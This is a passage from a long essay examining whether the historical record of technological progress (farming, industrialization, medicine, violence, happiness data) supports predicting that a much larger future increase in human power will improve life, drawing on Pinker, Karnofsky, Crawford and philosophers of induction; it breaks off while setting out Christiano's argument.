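# Does past technological progress predict the effects of a much larger increase in human power?

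## The argument from past progress and what its terms mean

The argument from past progress is that earlier increases in human power made life better, so further increases will too. In *The Future of Progress*, a chapter of *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker reports that world life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to 71 since the late eighteenth century, and that the share of people in extreme poverty has fallen from almost 90 percent to less than 10. Over the same two centuries, people learned to use steam, electricity, synthetic fertilizer, antibiotics and nuclear fission. Many people who know this record expect another large increase in human power to do good as well.

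Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. Earlier increases in human power made life better.
2. The next large increase will resemble the earlier ones in the respects that made them beneficial.
3. Therefore the next large increase will probably make life better.

The argument is inductive, so its premises, if true, would make the conclusion likely but not certain. Historians and economists can check the historical premise against data. The similarity premise concerns events that have not happened, so a defender has to support it indirectly, by working out what made the earlier increases beneficial and asking whether the same causes will operate again.

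People often leave the similarity premise unstated. In *On progress and prosperity* (2014), the researcher Paul Christiano restated the argument to criticize it and remarked that such reasoning shapes people's views more often than they spell it out.

### Who makes the argument, and how

Pinker grants that a rising line on a graph "cannot automatically be extrapolated", but says extrapolation is a good bet for many of his graphs. Developing countries, for example, are unlikely to close their schools and clinics just as they begin to enjoy the results. He adds that the improvements accumulate over long periods instead of moving in cycles, and that one gain helps produce others, since a richer world can better afford to protect the environment, police its gangs and teach its citizens. He also borrows a question the historian Thomas Macaulay asked in 1830: on what principle do people who see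 only improvement behind them expect only deterioration ahead?

Most of these reasons concern whether people will keep the gains they already have. Buildings will probably not become more flammable, as Pinker says, but that would be true even if human power stopped growing. The claim that new power will bring new gains needs further support. Pinker defends it partly by arguing that wealth buys remedies and partly by pointing out that fields such as genomics and materials science are flourishing.

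A fuller defence comes from the progress movement, a loose network of writers and organizations who study the causes of technological and economic growth and want more of it. Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, states the movement's central belief on the page for his book, *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*, as the idea that material progress leads to human progress. *Problem-solving is fundamental to human nature*, a chapter by Crawford, contains his best case for expecting this to continue. He concedes the sceptics' usual first point, that no trend lasts forever. Every oil field peaks, and every technology follows an S-shaped curve, growing fast and then levelling off. But he argues that growth continued because people moved to a new technology as the old one levelled off. Steam engines took over from water wheels, and internal combustion engines and then gas turbines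 followed. At each stage, a sober observer could see the coming limit but not yet the way around it, and the forecast of stagnation was wrong.

Crawford attributes this run of successes to a general human ability to solve problems. The space of possible inventions is enormous. Chemists estimate that there are more than 10<sup>60</sup> possible small molecules, while the large databases list about 10<sup>8</sup> known chemicals. But the space has structure, in that a small change to something that works often yields something else that works. Human intelligence can learn this structure and search far faster than blind trial. Crawford writes that pessimism would be logical if past progress had been a windfall, since luck runs out, but that if it came from this ability, the same cause will be present next time.

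This is the strongest form of the argument because it identifies a cause of progress, not just a trend. But the cause mainly supports the prediction that human power will keep growing. A search through 10<sup>60</sup> molecules can turn up poisons as well as drugs, so the prediction that growth will do good depends on the further claim that people will also find and repair the harms in time. Crawford accepts that he has to defend this claim, and he suggests treating any objection to progress as a claim that some particular problem cannot be solved.

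His favourite example is the ozone layer, which he discusses in another chapter, *The Surrender of the Gods, part 1*, on his Roots of Progress newsletter. Chlorine-containing chemicals in aerosols thinned this invisible layer several miles up, which raised the risk of skin cancer. Modern societies traced that chain of causes, which no society before the twentieth century could have done, and then phased out the chemicals almost completely. It is a good example of the pattern, but one success with a slow-moving hazard doesn't show how people would fare with a fast one.

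### What power means and how to measure it

Power here means the capacity of humanity, or of a group, to change the world as it intends. The Roots of Progress essays call much the same thing agency. The philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky, in *Summary of history (empowerment and well-being lens)*, calls it empowerment, meaning people's options and capabilities. He distinguishes it from well-being, meaning health, safety and fulfilment, and points out that more of one could mean less of the other. The distinction is necessary because if "power" already included good results, the historical premise would be true by definition, regardless of the evidence.

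Nobody can measure power in this broad sense directly, so writers use proxies such as energy use, output per person and the energy a weapon releases. Their values vary so widely that it helps to compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The number of orders of magnitude between two values is the base-ten logarithm of their ratio, so a hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude.

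A working adult can sustain about 75 watts (joules per second) of muscle power, within a range of 50 to 100, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the power of machines transformed the world*. A horse or ox can sustain about 600 watts. A strong man needs about 400 hours to till a hectare by hand, compared with about 65 using a pair of oxen.

In *World History and Energy* (2004), the energy historian Vaclav Smil traced the power of the largest "prime movers", the bodies and machines that turn a source of energy into motion. The largest Roman waterwheels delivered 2 kilowatts, and in 1700 the best machines still delivered no more than 8. Watt's steam engines raised the peak to 100 kilowatts by about 1800. Turbines reached 10 megawatts in 1900 and eventually 1.5 gigawatts.

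The table shows this series alongside four others. The figure for world wealth comes from Pinker and the rest come from Smil. The orders of magnitude are calculated from these figures.

| Measure | Earlier value | Later value | Increase | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest source of steady mechanical power | under 100 watts (late Neolithic forager) | 1.5 gigawatts (steam turbine, 20th century) | about 15 million times | about 7 |
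| Commercial energy per person per year | 14 gigajoules (1900) | about 60 gigajoules (2000) | about 4 times | 0.6 |
| World population | 1.6 billion (1900) | 6.1 billion (2000) | about 4 times | 0.6 |
| Total world wealth | two centuries ago | 2010s | about 100 times | 2 |
| Energy released by one weapon | a forager's arrow | Soviet thermonuclear bomb (1961) | about 10<sup>16</sup> times | about 16 |

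The wealth row covers a period when the world's population grew from roughly one billion to more than seven billion, so a hundredfold rise in total wealth comes to roughly ten to fifteen times per person. In the bomb row, Smil's figure of 100 megatons (the energy of a hundred million tons of TNT) is the design yield. The tested version released about half as much, which makes little difference to a comparison that spans 16 orders of magnitude.

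How fast power has grown depends on whether one counts in watts or in orders of magnitude. Smil correctly observes that, in watts, more than 99 percent of the rise in peak machine power came in the twentieth century. But peak power rose by a little under two orders of magnitude between the Neolithic and 1700, about three between 1700 and 1900, and a little over two after that. Counting in orders of magnitude favours the argument from past progress, because another tenfold rise then looks like one more step of a familiar size. A sceptic can reply that, in watts, each tenfold rise adds nine times the power already reached.

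The phrase "the next large increase" is ambiguous in the same way. In *The Unlimited Horizon, part 2*, another chapter from the Roots of Progress newsletter, Crawford suggests that people today are as poor by the standards of the future as the people of 1800 are by today's, and he considers what a tenfold rise in world energy use would require. Multiplying Smil's figures for population and energy per person shows that total commercial energy use grew about sixteenfold during the twentieth century. A tenfold rise would therefore be nothing new as a ratio, but it would bring energy use to a level far outside anything people have lived with. The rise could also be gradual. *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the physics blog Do the Math, found that total energy use in the United States had grown by about 2.9 percent a year since 1650, a rate that multiplies it by ten roughly every eighty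 years.

The proxies also differ in whose power they measure. Energy per person is an average, and it rose only fourfold in the century when world living standards improved most. The figures for the largest turbine and the largest bomb measure what one organization can do with one device, and they rose by enormous factors. The fourfold rise in the average is therefore poor evidence about what happens when the power of the largest devices grows a millionfold.

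No proxy measures well-being, either. Smil notes that the Soviet Union was the world's largest producer of oil and gas before it collapsed, while its citizens lived in poverty and fear. Conversely, smallpox vaccination gave people control over a major killer while using almost no energy.

### Four claims that people often run together

Discussions of progress tend to slide between four claims:

- Past progress was good.
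- The next increase in power will be good.
- Faster progress is good.
- Progress is better than stagnation.

Only the claim about the past can be checked against the historical record. A person can accept it and still doubt the prediction. In *Has Life Gotten Better?*, Karnofsky agrees that life improved rapidly after the Industrial Revolution but questions whether a few good centuries justify confidence about what comes next.

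The claim about speed needs its own defence even if the prediction is right. When a beneficial technology arrives ten years early, people enjoy it for ten more years but have ten fewer years to prepare for its side effects. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, argues that the value of speeding up progress depends on whether doing so also brings forward the end of humanity.

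The argument from past progress, as numbered above, is only a prediction about the effects of the next increase in power. It is easy to confuse with the claim that stagnation would be worse. Pinker warns that things could get ugly if economies stop growing, and *Making energy too cheap to meter*, in Works in Progress, traces the slowdown of recent decades to the rationing of energy. Even if both are right and stagnation would be bad, the next increase in power could be the lesser evil and still leave people worse off than they are today. The comparison with stagnation also leaves out other options, since a society can hurry some technologies and hold back others.

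### Average quality of life and survival

"Made life better" can mean that the average person lived longer, ate better and suffered less, or that humanity became more likely to survive and keep what it had gained. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord separates the two by drawing a curve of how well humanity is doing at each moment and treating the area under it as the value of the whole future. Quality of life is the height of the curve and survival determines its length, so the same change can improve people's lives and shorten humanity's future.

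Evidence about the height may be a poor guide to the length. Life expectancy and income reflect what happens to billions of people every year, so a change for the worse soon appears in the data. A catastrophe that ends civilization would appear only once. If some new technology carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of such a catastrophe each year, seventy years would still pass without one about 93 percent of the time, and the graphs of health and wealth for those years could look exactly as they would without the danger.

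Pinker makes this distinction in his own book. He discusses nuclear war, climate change and other threats of catastrophe in separate chapters, and when he projects the trends forward he considers only setbacks that fall short of global disaster. Defenders of progress do have more direct evidence about survival. The Roots of Progress compares the Black Death, which killed 30 percent or more of the populations it swept through, with the 1918 influenza, which killed about 3 percent, and covid, which killed about 0.3 percent. Better medicine surely explains part of that decline, but the three pandemics were caused by different germs, so part of it must also reflect how deadly each germ was to begin with.

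### Two challenges to the similarity premise

One criticism of the similarity premise is that the same kind of power may have different effects when there is far more of it. On this view, the record of past progress could be entirely accurate about the amounts of power people have had so far and still be a poor guide to the effects of much larger amounts.

The other challenge is that a new kind of power may remove a condition on which the earlier good outcomes depended. This challenge applies even if the increase in power is not especially large, because a modest amount of a new kind could be enough.

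## What earlier increases in power did to people's lives

Whether earlier increases in power made life better depends a good deal on how far back one starts. Karnofsky wrote the series of posts that begins with *Has Life Gotten Better?* because he thought the usual evidence started too late. He checked the start date of every figure but one in the part of Steven Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* that argues for progress. Only 6 of the 73 begin before 1700, and only one, on the size of the world economy, begins before 1300. He doesn't fault Pinker for this, since the book is about the period since the Enlightenment. But people had been gaining new powers for thousands of years before that, so judging what such increases usually do requires the earlier cases too.

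Karnofsky's own conclusions, which he calls tentative, differ from period to period.

| Period | Karnofsky's view of the average person's life |
|---|---|
| Foraging, before about 10,000 BCE | Little known, but probably worse than life in rich countries today |
| Adoption of farming | Probably a change for the worse |
| Early farming to about 1700 | No clear trend |
| The last few centuries | Rapid improvement, to the highest level so far |

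### How Karnofsky built his chart

Karnofsky summed up these conclusions in a curve of average quality of life over the past 300,000 years. When he put years on the horizontal axis, the period before farming filled almost the whole chart, so he used the number of people who had lived up to each point instead. He based the curve's height mostly on the logarithm of world income per person, because most of the other things he had looked at seemed to rise when income did.

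He then raised his estimate of foragers' quality of life because he believed that people lived better before farming than just after it, which income estimates alone would not show. He assumed that 75 percent of people before farming lived in nomadic and fairly equal bands, and counted that way of life as equivalent to a fourfold rise in income. He calls this "somewhat arbitrary" and says he wanted the result to stay well below today's quality of life.

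Karnofsky therefore built the dip at the start of farming into the chart, so the chart is not evidence that it happened. The bonus is also large. By the income figures he gives elsewhere in the series, average income grew by at most about two-thirds between the beginning of history and 1700, much less than fourfold. The chart fairly represents one careful reader's judgement, but the evidence for that judgement has to come from bones, burial sites and parish records.

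### Life before farming

Researchers can learn about life before farming either by studying old skeletons or by studying recent foragers and assuming that ancient ones lived similarly. That assumption is shaky, because recent foragers mostly live in deserts and rainforests that farmers didn't want, and many have traded with farmers for centuries.

Among recent foragers, about 20 percent of children died before their first birthday and 35 percent before the age of 15, according to Karnofsky's averages of the available figures in *Was life better in hunter-gatherer times?* In rich countries today, less than 1 percent die in childhood. Foragers are also short, which usually means that they went hungry or were often ill as children. In six of seven forager societies with measurements, the average man stood under 5 feet 3 inches, compared with 5 feet 9 inches in the United States.

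Foragers also seem to have had less free time than is popularly believed. An early estimate put the working week of the Ju/'hoansi of southern Africa at 12 to 19 hours, but it counted only time spent finding food in the bush. They worked well over 40 hours a week when cooking, toolmaking, child care and fetching water are included.

Studies of recent foragers suggest a life expectancy of around 35 years, about the same as in Sweden in the 1750s. Estimates from prehistoric skeletons are closer to 20, although the researchers who compared the two suspected that the skeletal estimates were biased. In *Did life get better during the pre-industrial era?*, Karnofsky says that if he trusted the lower estimates, he might conclude that health had improved slowly through almost all of history. He would then be more inclined, as he once was, to expect further advances to help.

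### What farming did to health

Farming greatly increased human power by letting a given area of land feed many more people. The world's population rose from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to about 10 million by 7,000 BCE. We can't infer from this growth that the average person was better off, and the best evidence on that question comes from height.

In the 1980s, archaeologists found that in many places where people took up farming, adults became shorter and had more signs of bone disease. The review *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* reports that later work has mostly confirmed this. It also gives the usual explanation, which is that early farmers ate a narrower range of foods, risked famine when a crop failed, and caught more infections because they lived close together in permanent villages. Another review, *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture*, cites 14 analyses, covering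 Europe, Africa, Asia and the Americas, that found a fall in height. The fall seems to have been especially large in South Asia, where *Ancient origins of low lean mass among South Asians* puts it at about 9 centimetres for men.

Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, studied 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and described stunted growth followed by 6,000 years of gradual recovery.

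Shorter skeletons don't necessarily mean worse health, however, because the farmers who migrated into Europe from the southeast may have been shorter by descent than the foragers they replaced. *The population genomics of archaeological transition in west Iberia* supports this with ancient DNA, which suggests that European foragers had genes for tallness and that genetic height dropped sharply when farming arrived. *An integrative skeletal and paleogenomic analysis of stature variation* (Marciniak, Bergey and colleagues, 2022) separated the effects of ancestry and health by using DNA and bones from 167 prehistoric Europeans to compare the height each person's genes predicted with the height that person reached. People of the Neolithic, the period of the first farmers, were shorter than their genes predicted.

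Archaeology's *Europe's First Farmers May Have Been Shorter Than Expected* (2022) reports that the farmers were about 1.5 inches shorter than earlier foragers, and that people had regained most of that height by the Iron Age. Marciniak cautioned that more data were needed on the genes involved and the causes of the decline. Still, this is the best evidence that European farmers grew up in worse health, because it answers the most obvious objection to the older studies.

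The strongest evidence that researchers have overstated farming's harm comes from Stock, Pomeroy and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term trends in human body size track regional variation in subsistence transitions*. They measured 3,507 skeletons from 366 sites in seven regions and found that people in some regions were getting smaller long before they farmed. Men in the Levant, in the eastern Mediterranean, became shorter between about 20,000 and 9,000 years ago. Their height then stayed roughly level for six thousand years, with farming established. Body size was also stable in China. People in Central and Northern Europe eventually grew taller, at about the time the ability to digest milk as an adult was spreading.

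Stock and colleagues think the older studies were wrong to compare "foragers" with "farmers" as if people had switched within a generation. Where people domesticated their own crops, they spent thousands of years gathering and tending wild grain while still hunting. A before-and-after comparison can therefore make farming look responsible for a decline that had already begun. But people in the Levant were already settling down and relying more on grain during the millennia when their bodies were getting smaller, so the early decline could be part of the harm done by the same long change in how people got their food.

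Height also leaves out most of what makes a life good. Karnofsky gives more weight to social changes. Settled societies, unlike most nomadic ones, had permanent rulers, and many had slaves. Farming may also have meant more work. *Contemporary small-scale subsistence populations offer unique insights into human musculoskeletal health* reports that among the Agta of the Philippines, who both forage and farm, people who spend more time farming have less leisure, and that children in farming societies generally start work earlier.

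Farming therefore probably damaged health in many places, but unevenly, and less than the older literature suggested. Still, it did little for the average person, which is enough to weaken the argument from past progress. Even in the Levant and China, where the record is relatively favourable, people's bodies stayed about the same size while humanity's power grew enormously. A defender of the argument can answer that farming let many more people exist, and that this was good in itself. But that changes the meaning of "made life better" from the quality of lives to the number of them.

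### From the first farms to 1700

There are few usable records of the following ten thousand years, until about 1300 CE, and Karnofsky found it surprisingly hard to find researchers willing to draw conclusions from the bones of this period. The few data series that exist mostly show little change. They show no improvement in child mortality from about 400 BCE, or in height in Europe from about the year zero. Several scholars say only that life expectancy in ancient Rome was probably between 20 and 30 years.

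Incomes rose, but slowly by modern standards. Karnofsky's figures imply that income per person grew by less than 15 percent in all the time before 500 BCE, did not grow again until after 1000 CE, then rose about 20 percent by 1300 and another 20 percent by 1700. Much of the early growth seems to have gone into larger buildings, better tools and finer ornaments. Karnofsky thinks it quite plausible that people in this period were becoming richer and more powerful without becoming better off.

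By Smil's figures, peak power rose roughly eightyfold between the Neolithic and 1700, yet children in 1700 were dying about as often as they had two thousand years earlier. The historical premise, as people usually state it, implies that an increase of that size should have made ordinary life noticeably better. The measurements are so sparse that they could miss slow gains, and perhaps slow losses as well.

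### The improvement since 1800

Both the evidence and people's lives become much better after 1800. In England and Wales in 1851, a newborn had about a two-thirds chance of reaching adulthood and less than a 40 percent chance of reaching 60, according to Big Think's *The Well-Lived Life*, another chapter of Crawford's book. More than 95 percent of babies born there today will reach 60. Over roughly the past two centuries, literacy rose from 12 percent of the world's people to 87 percent. *The Good Society* (Kenworthy 2025) puts the extreme poverty rate at around 80 percent in 1820, somewhat below Pinker's figure, but the fall since then is huge on either estimate.

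Karnofsky went through the charts on Our World in Data, a website that collects long-run statistics, and chose those relevant to quality of life before considering whether they showed improvement. Nearly everything he could measure had improved or stayed level. But obesity has risen since 1975 and deaths from drug use since 1990, and suicide rates have not changed much in the long run. Kenworthy adds climate change, which he considers the most important exception. None of this comes close to outweighing the fall in child deaths, and hardly anyone who has looked at the data disputes that human life improved on average. In Britain, wages rose slowly in the early decades of industry, so workers waited some time for their share of the gains.

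### Violent deaths

Violence is the most disputed part of the long historical record. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), Pinker estimated that about 15 percent of people in prehistoric small-scale societies died by violence. If so, ordinary life has become far safer, and might have been getting safer for most of history.

Critics objected that many of the societies in his sample farmed or lived in permanent villages, while most early humans were probably nomadic foragers. *Unraveling the evidence about violence among very early humans*, a post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, tests the objection with 30 societies. The median society had 420 violent deaths per 100,000 people a year. Karnofsky could identify only three of the 30 as nomadic foragers, and their rates were 330, 160 and 42. That suggests violence went up when people settled down. But even the lowest of those rates is several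 times Karnofsky's lower estimate for the world today, 7.4.

Thomson and Halstead, in *Violence Before Agriculture*, examined the evidence more thoroughly for William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. They used only the recent foragers who seemed the best guide to ancient ones, and they collected data on 13,732 skeletons from before farming. They concluded that Pinker's 15 percent is much too high for that period and that farming significantly increased lethal violence, mostly through war. Farmers have stores of food worth stealing and can't easily run away from their fields. Pinker, who reviewed the report, called it thorough and fair but disagreed with some of its conclusions.

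Only 154 of those skeletons are more than 14,000 years old, so there is very little evidence about most of human existence, and a single cemetery can change the estimated rate of violence. At Jebel Sahaba in Sudan, 24 of 59 skeletons have marks of violence, according to Scientific American's *New Study of Prehistoric Skeletons Undermines Claim*, and this site accounts for almost all of the high rate that Thomson and Halstead found for the Paleolithic.

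Pinker cites a study of 900 Native American skeletons from before Columbus, in which 13.4 percent of hunter-gatherers had injuries from violence, compared with 2.7 percent of people from the cities of the Andes and Mesoamerica. Living under a state may have made people safer. Karnofsky is wary of relying on one study, and he points out that fewer than a tenth of the world's people lived in cities at any time before 1800.

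The comparison with modern times depends on the years chosen. Thomson and Halstead estimate that foragers' rate of violent death was about 1.4 to 1.7 times that of the twentieth century, including the world wars, but at least 13 times that of 2000 to 2019. They add that modern medicine saves many wounded people who would once have died, so the twentieth century may have been about as violent as foraging life, though fewer of its victims died. Two relatively peaceful decades are also weak evidence about the coming century, because a few very large wars account for so much of the death toll.

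Lethal violence most likely rose with farming and fell much later. In Western Europe, homicide rates were falling from about 1300, well before the Enlightenment.

### Whether people became happier

Health and safety are easier to measure than whether people enjoy their lives. Income per person in Canada rose about thirtyfold between 1820 and 2022, but Canadians are unlikely to have become thirty times as happy. At any one time, richer people report being happier, and so do people in richer countries. The relation is roughly logarithmic, so a 10 percent raise adds about the same amount of happiness at any salary.

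Researchers disagree about whether people in a country become happier as it grows richer. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin pointed out that Americans had grown much richer since the Second World War without reporting more happiness, a puzzle now known as the Easterlin paradox. The economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers argued in 2008 that the paradox disappears with better data. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor replied in 2022 that it remains over long enough periods. Much of the disagreement is about how long a period to study, because happiness and income rise and fall together over short ones.

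In his chapter in Big Think, Crawford grants Easterlin's side for the sake of argument. He says people get used to what they have and judge their lives by what they expected, so happiness surveys measure something closer to how fast life is improving than to how good it is. He proposes measuring well-being by whether people can achieve their goals and live by their values.

This is a reasonable account of the surveys, but it weakens the argument somewhat, because Crawford can't treat surveys as a poor guide when they show no improvement and then rely on them when they do. He could therefore make little use of Kenworthy's report that the share of the world's people whom Gallup classes as "thriving" has risen by 10 percentage points since 2007. His proposed measure is also close to a measure of power itself, so it blurs the distinction between empowerment and well-being that the historical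 premise depends on.

The largest gain since 1800 is that a much larger share of children survive to adulthood. Surveys of adults miss this gain because they leave out everyone who died in childhood. It therefore supports the defender's case even if the average adult is no happier than in 1820.

### People and animals on the other side

An average also hides the difference between people who gained a power and people who had it used against them. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British and Egyptian army with machine guns and modern artillery killed around ten thousand men and lost about fifty. Over more than three centuries, European and American ships carried some 12.5 million captive Africans across the Atlantic. In the Americas, conquest and the diseases the conquerors brought killed a large majority of the native population.

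Some of the data on violence fit this pattern. In Scientific American's *War Scholar Critiques New Study of Roots of Violence*, the scholar accepts an estimate that violence caused about 2 percent of deaths among ancestral humans. He points out that the rate rose as societies became more complex, and in bands and tribes after contact with expanding colonial powers.

The gains from technological progress did spread. People in formerly colonized countries now live far longer than their ancestors did, partly because vaccines and antibiotics work just as well on them. But this took generations, and the people who died in the conquests never benefited. Anyone who forecasts that "human power" will do good has to specify who will hold that power and over whom.

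The clearest harm has been to animals. Karnofsky dates the really brutal, factory-like treatment of farm animals to the 1930s and thinks it has mostly got worse since. People now slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, about ten for every living person, and most of them are chickens. Karnofsky left animals out of his chart because including them would make the overall trend too hard to judge.

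How much this matters depends on how much an animal's suffering counts, which historical data can't settle. Someone who cares only about human welfare can set it aside, but there are so many chickens that anyone who counts a chicken's suffering as even a small fraction of a person's may conclude that the last century made the world worse. Either way, people gained the power, and the animals harmed by it had no means of objecting.

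### Counting the cases

The record of progress provides very little to base a rule on, because it contains only two or three large changes. The spread of industry and modern medicine was very good for people. The adoption of farming, a change of similar size, was probably bad for people, or at best neutral, for thousands of years. The rise of states and cities might count as a third, but nobody knows its effects. Many people see a long series of successes, perhaps because the graphs have so many points, but the yearly figures for child mortality since 1800 all come from the spread of industry and modern medicine.

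Karnofsky draws a similar lesson from his own table of history, in which half of the twelve columns cover the last 200 years. He concludes that because people alive today have so few precedents, there are serious limits to what history can teach them.

Britain, Japan and South Korea might each count as a separate success, since they industrialized at different times under very different governments and life got better in all of them. That makes it less likely that the gains were a British accident. But farming also began independently in several parts of the world, and if every industrializing country is a case, then so is every region that took up farming. Results in those regions ranged from a large loss of height in South Asia to a stable record in China. Later industrializers also copied machines and medicines from earlier ones, so their successes aren't fully independent.

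Farming was probably worth it in the end, since without it there would have been no cities, science or vaccines. But anyone who predicted in 8000 BCE that farming would make life better would have been wrong for hundreds of generations. If the next increase in power follows the same course, a benefit that arrives ten thousand years later will be little comfort to the people living through it.

### The reply that only the modern period counts

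The best answer to this is that early farming is the wrong comparison. Early farmers had no science, so they couldn't find out why their children were dying, and they had no way to remove a ruler who took their grain. Since the Enlightenment, many societies have had both research and governments that answer to the public. Kenworthy lists science, democracy, markets, schools and the welfare state among the causes of progress, and most of these are recent in their modern form. On this view, the millennia before 1700, when people's lives improved little, support the argument because they show what happens when power grows without those institutions.

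This reply is plausible, and it explains the timing better than a trend alone does. But it leaves the argument with a single case. A defender who discards everything before the Enlightenment can no longer appeal to the long run of history, and must rely on correctly identifying what made the last two or three centuries different.

The Scientific Revolution began in the 1500s, but child mortality had not begun to fall by 1800. Medicine did very little good until the mid-nineteenth century, when surgeons began to use anaesthetics and carbolic acid. Science therefore took some three centuries to do much for most people's health, and improving health must also have required something else, such as wealth, sanitation or enough accumulated knowledge.

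The reply also assumes that the institutions will survive the next increase in power. A defender can't take this for granted, because a new technology can change who holds power over whom. Farming is a discouraging precedent. If Karnofsky is right, people in fairly equal bands adopted a more productive way of getting food and ended up with permanent rulers and slavery. Nobody had to plan this, because stored grain and fixed fields made it easier for some people to control others.

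Those institutions have mostly protected the people they answer to. Britain had a parliament and excellent scientists when its army killed thousands of Sudanese at Omdurman, and factory farming developed in democracies. If power improved lives because of accountability, we should expect the next increase to do most for people who can vote, sue or strike, and to be much less reliable for everyone else.

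## When a past trend can be projected forward

Whether the record of the last two centuries supports a forecast depends on what justifies inferring the future from the past. Philosophers have long argued about whether such inferences can be justified at all, but both sides in the dispute about progress make them every day, so the useful question here is why some patterns are safer to project than others.

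In *On Induction* (1912), the philosopher Bertrand Russell described a chicken whose owner feeds it every day and then wrings its neck. Russell accepted the inductive principle that the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more likely they are to occur together next time. By that principle, the chicken's evidence that its owner would feed it was strongest on the morning he killed it.

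Russell still saw value in induction, since without it we would have no reason to expect bread to be more nourishing than a stone. He pointed out that a probability depends on all the evidence a person has. Someone who has seen only white swans can reasonably expect the next one to be white, but should be less sure if they also know that colour varies a lot within many animal species. In the same way, the chicken needed to know why the man was feeding it, which it could not have learned from more meals.

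### Two curves that fit the same record

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed that the same observations always fit more than one pattern. He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if someone examines them before some future date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both descriptions equally well. But an emerald first examined after that date would have to be blue to be grue.

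Nobody really expects blue emeralds. But a realistic version of the problem arises whenever someone extends a line beyond its data. Suppose that P stands for human power, that the historical record runs from P = 1 to P = 10, and that two people propose different formulas for how much the average person benefits:

- Curve A: benefit = log<sub>10</sub>(P)
- Curve B: benefit = log<sub>10</sub>(P) − P/1000

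On curve A, every tenfold increase in power adds one unit of benefit. Curve B is curve A minus a harm that grows in proportion to power.

| Power (P) | Benefit on curve A | Benefit on curve B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 4 | −6 |

The curves differ by at most 0.01 over the whole historical record, so an observer at P = 10 would see the same steady improvement on either one. Curve B then peaks at about P = 434, drops below its starting level at about P = 3,550, and ends in disaster.

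More data of the same kind would help very slowly. If each measurement of benefit had a typical error of 0.1, the observer would need about 400 independent measurements at P = 10 before a gap of 0.01 equaled two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. There are only two or three independent historical cases, and nobody can measure their benefits that precisely.

The observer could learn much more by measuring the harm separately. At P = 10 the harm is too small to notice in the total, but it doubles whenever power doubles, while the benefit rises by only 0.3 each time. By counting the accidents or poisonings that make up the harm, the observer could spot this long before the peak. Knowing the mechanism would also help. If the benefit levels off because people can eat only so much food, and the harm comes from a waste product that builds up with every unit of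 output, the observer has good reason to expect curve B. Trials can also provide evidence if the harm depends on how much power people use in one place, because one factory or region may already have reached P = 1,000.

The example doesn't favour pessimism, because the formula log<sub>10</sub>(P) + P/1000 fits the record equally well and gives a benefit of 14 at P = 10,000. The example also doesn't show that all these curves are equally likely. Many people would reasonably start with curve A because it is the simplest, but simplicity is weak evidence about what happens three orders of magnitude beyond the data.

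### Local facts, laws and trends

The philosopher of science John Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, argues that no general rule of inference can pick out the right pattern. He compares two arguments: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. The arguments have the same form, but chemists rely on the first without hesitation, and the second is poor.

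Norton attributes the difference to the materials. Bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties, whereas "wax" refers to various mixtures of hydrocarbons. He concludes that every induction is justified by facts about its particular subject, which he summarizes as "All induction is local." The generalization about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which comes in several forms with different melting points.

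If Norton is right, the argument from past progress needs some fact that makes increases in human power alike, as samples of bismuth are. But "human power" seems more like "wax", because it covers things as different as vaccines, ploughs, machine guns and battery cages. A defender can narrow the class, for example to new medical treatments in countries that test them before use, which have a fairly uniform record. The inference is then safer, but it covers much less of what people may invent next.

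In *The Facts of the Matter* (2005), a discussion of Norton's theory, the philosopher Daniel Steel objects that facts alone don't settle the main disputes about induction, because these depend on judgements about its proper standards and aims. This seems to apply to progress. Two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about how much evidence to demand, because one worries more about delaying a cure and the other about causing a disaster.

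The philosopher Karl Popper made a related distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). A law applies wherever its conditions hold. For example, if a certain kind of thread can carry only one pound, any such thread will break under two. A trend describes what happened during some period of history, and it continues only as long as the conditions behind it do. In passages that appear in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper criticizes writers who treat trends as unconditional, such as a general tendency towards "a better and happier state". He suggests finding out what a trend depends on by repeatedly trying to imagine conditions under which it would disappear. The trend Marx described towards the accumulation of factories and machines, for instance, would probably not survive a rapid fall in population.

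According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper argued that history cannot be predicted far in advance the way eclipses can, because such predictions work only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, as the solar system nearly is and human society is not. Society also changes as knowledge grows, and nobody can know today what people will only discover later, which is a particular problem for forecasts about technology.

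A trend can be projected forward when we know the conditions it depends on. Demographers can predict fairly well how many 70-year-olds a country will have in ten years, because those people are already 60 and death rates change slowly. The view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Popper, that trends can't support predictions at all, is therefore too strong. A defender of progress can make the same kind of conditional forecast, that life will keep improving as long as certain causes continue, but then has to identify those causes. Popper's argument also counts against anyone who confidently predicts ruin.

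### Christiano's argument from a known cause

In *On progress and prosperity*, Paul Christiano does not object to the form of the argument from past progress. If two things have gone together in the past, that is some evidence that they will go together again. His reply depends on how learning why they went together affects this evidence.

A falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, but a person who already knows the air pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer. Knowing the pressure "screens off" the barometer from the storm. In the same way, a past record adds nothing to a forecast if the mechanism is already known. In symbols, P(Y | M, R) = P(Y | M), where M is the mechanism, R is the past record and Y is the outcome. A forecaster who knows the mechanism should therefore predict the new case from it rather than from past cases.

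Christiano applies this to progress in the following steps.

1. Better technology at a given time improves people's lives at that time.
2. It also helps people develop still better technology afterwards.
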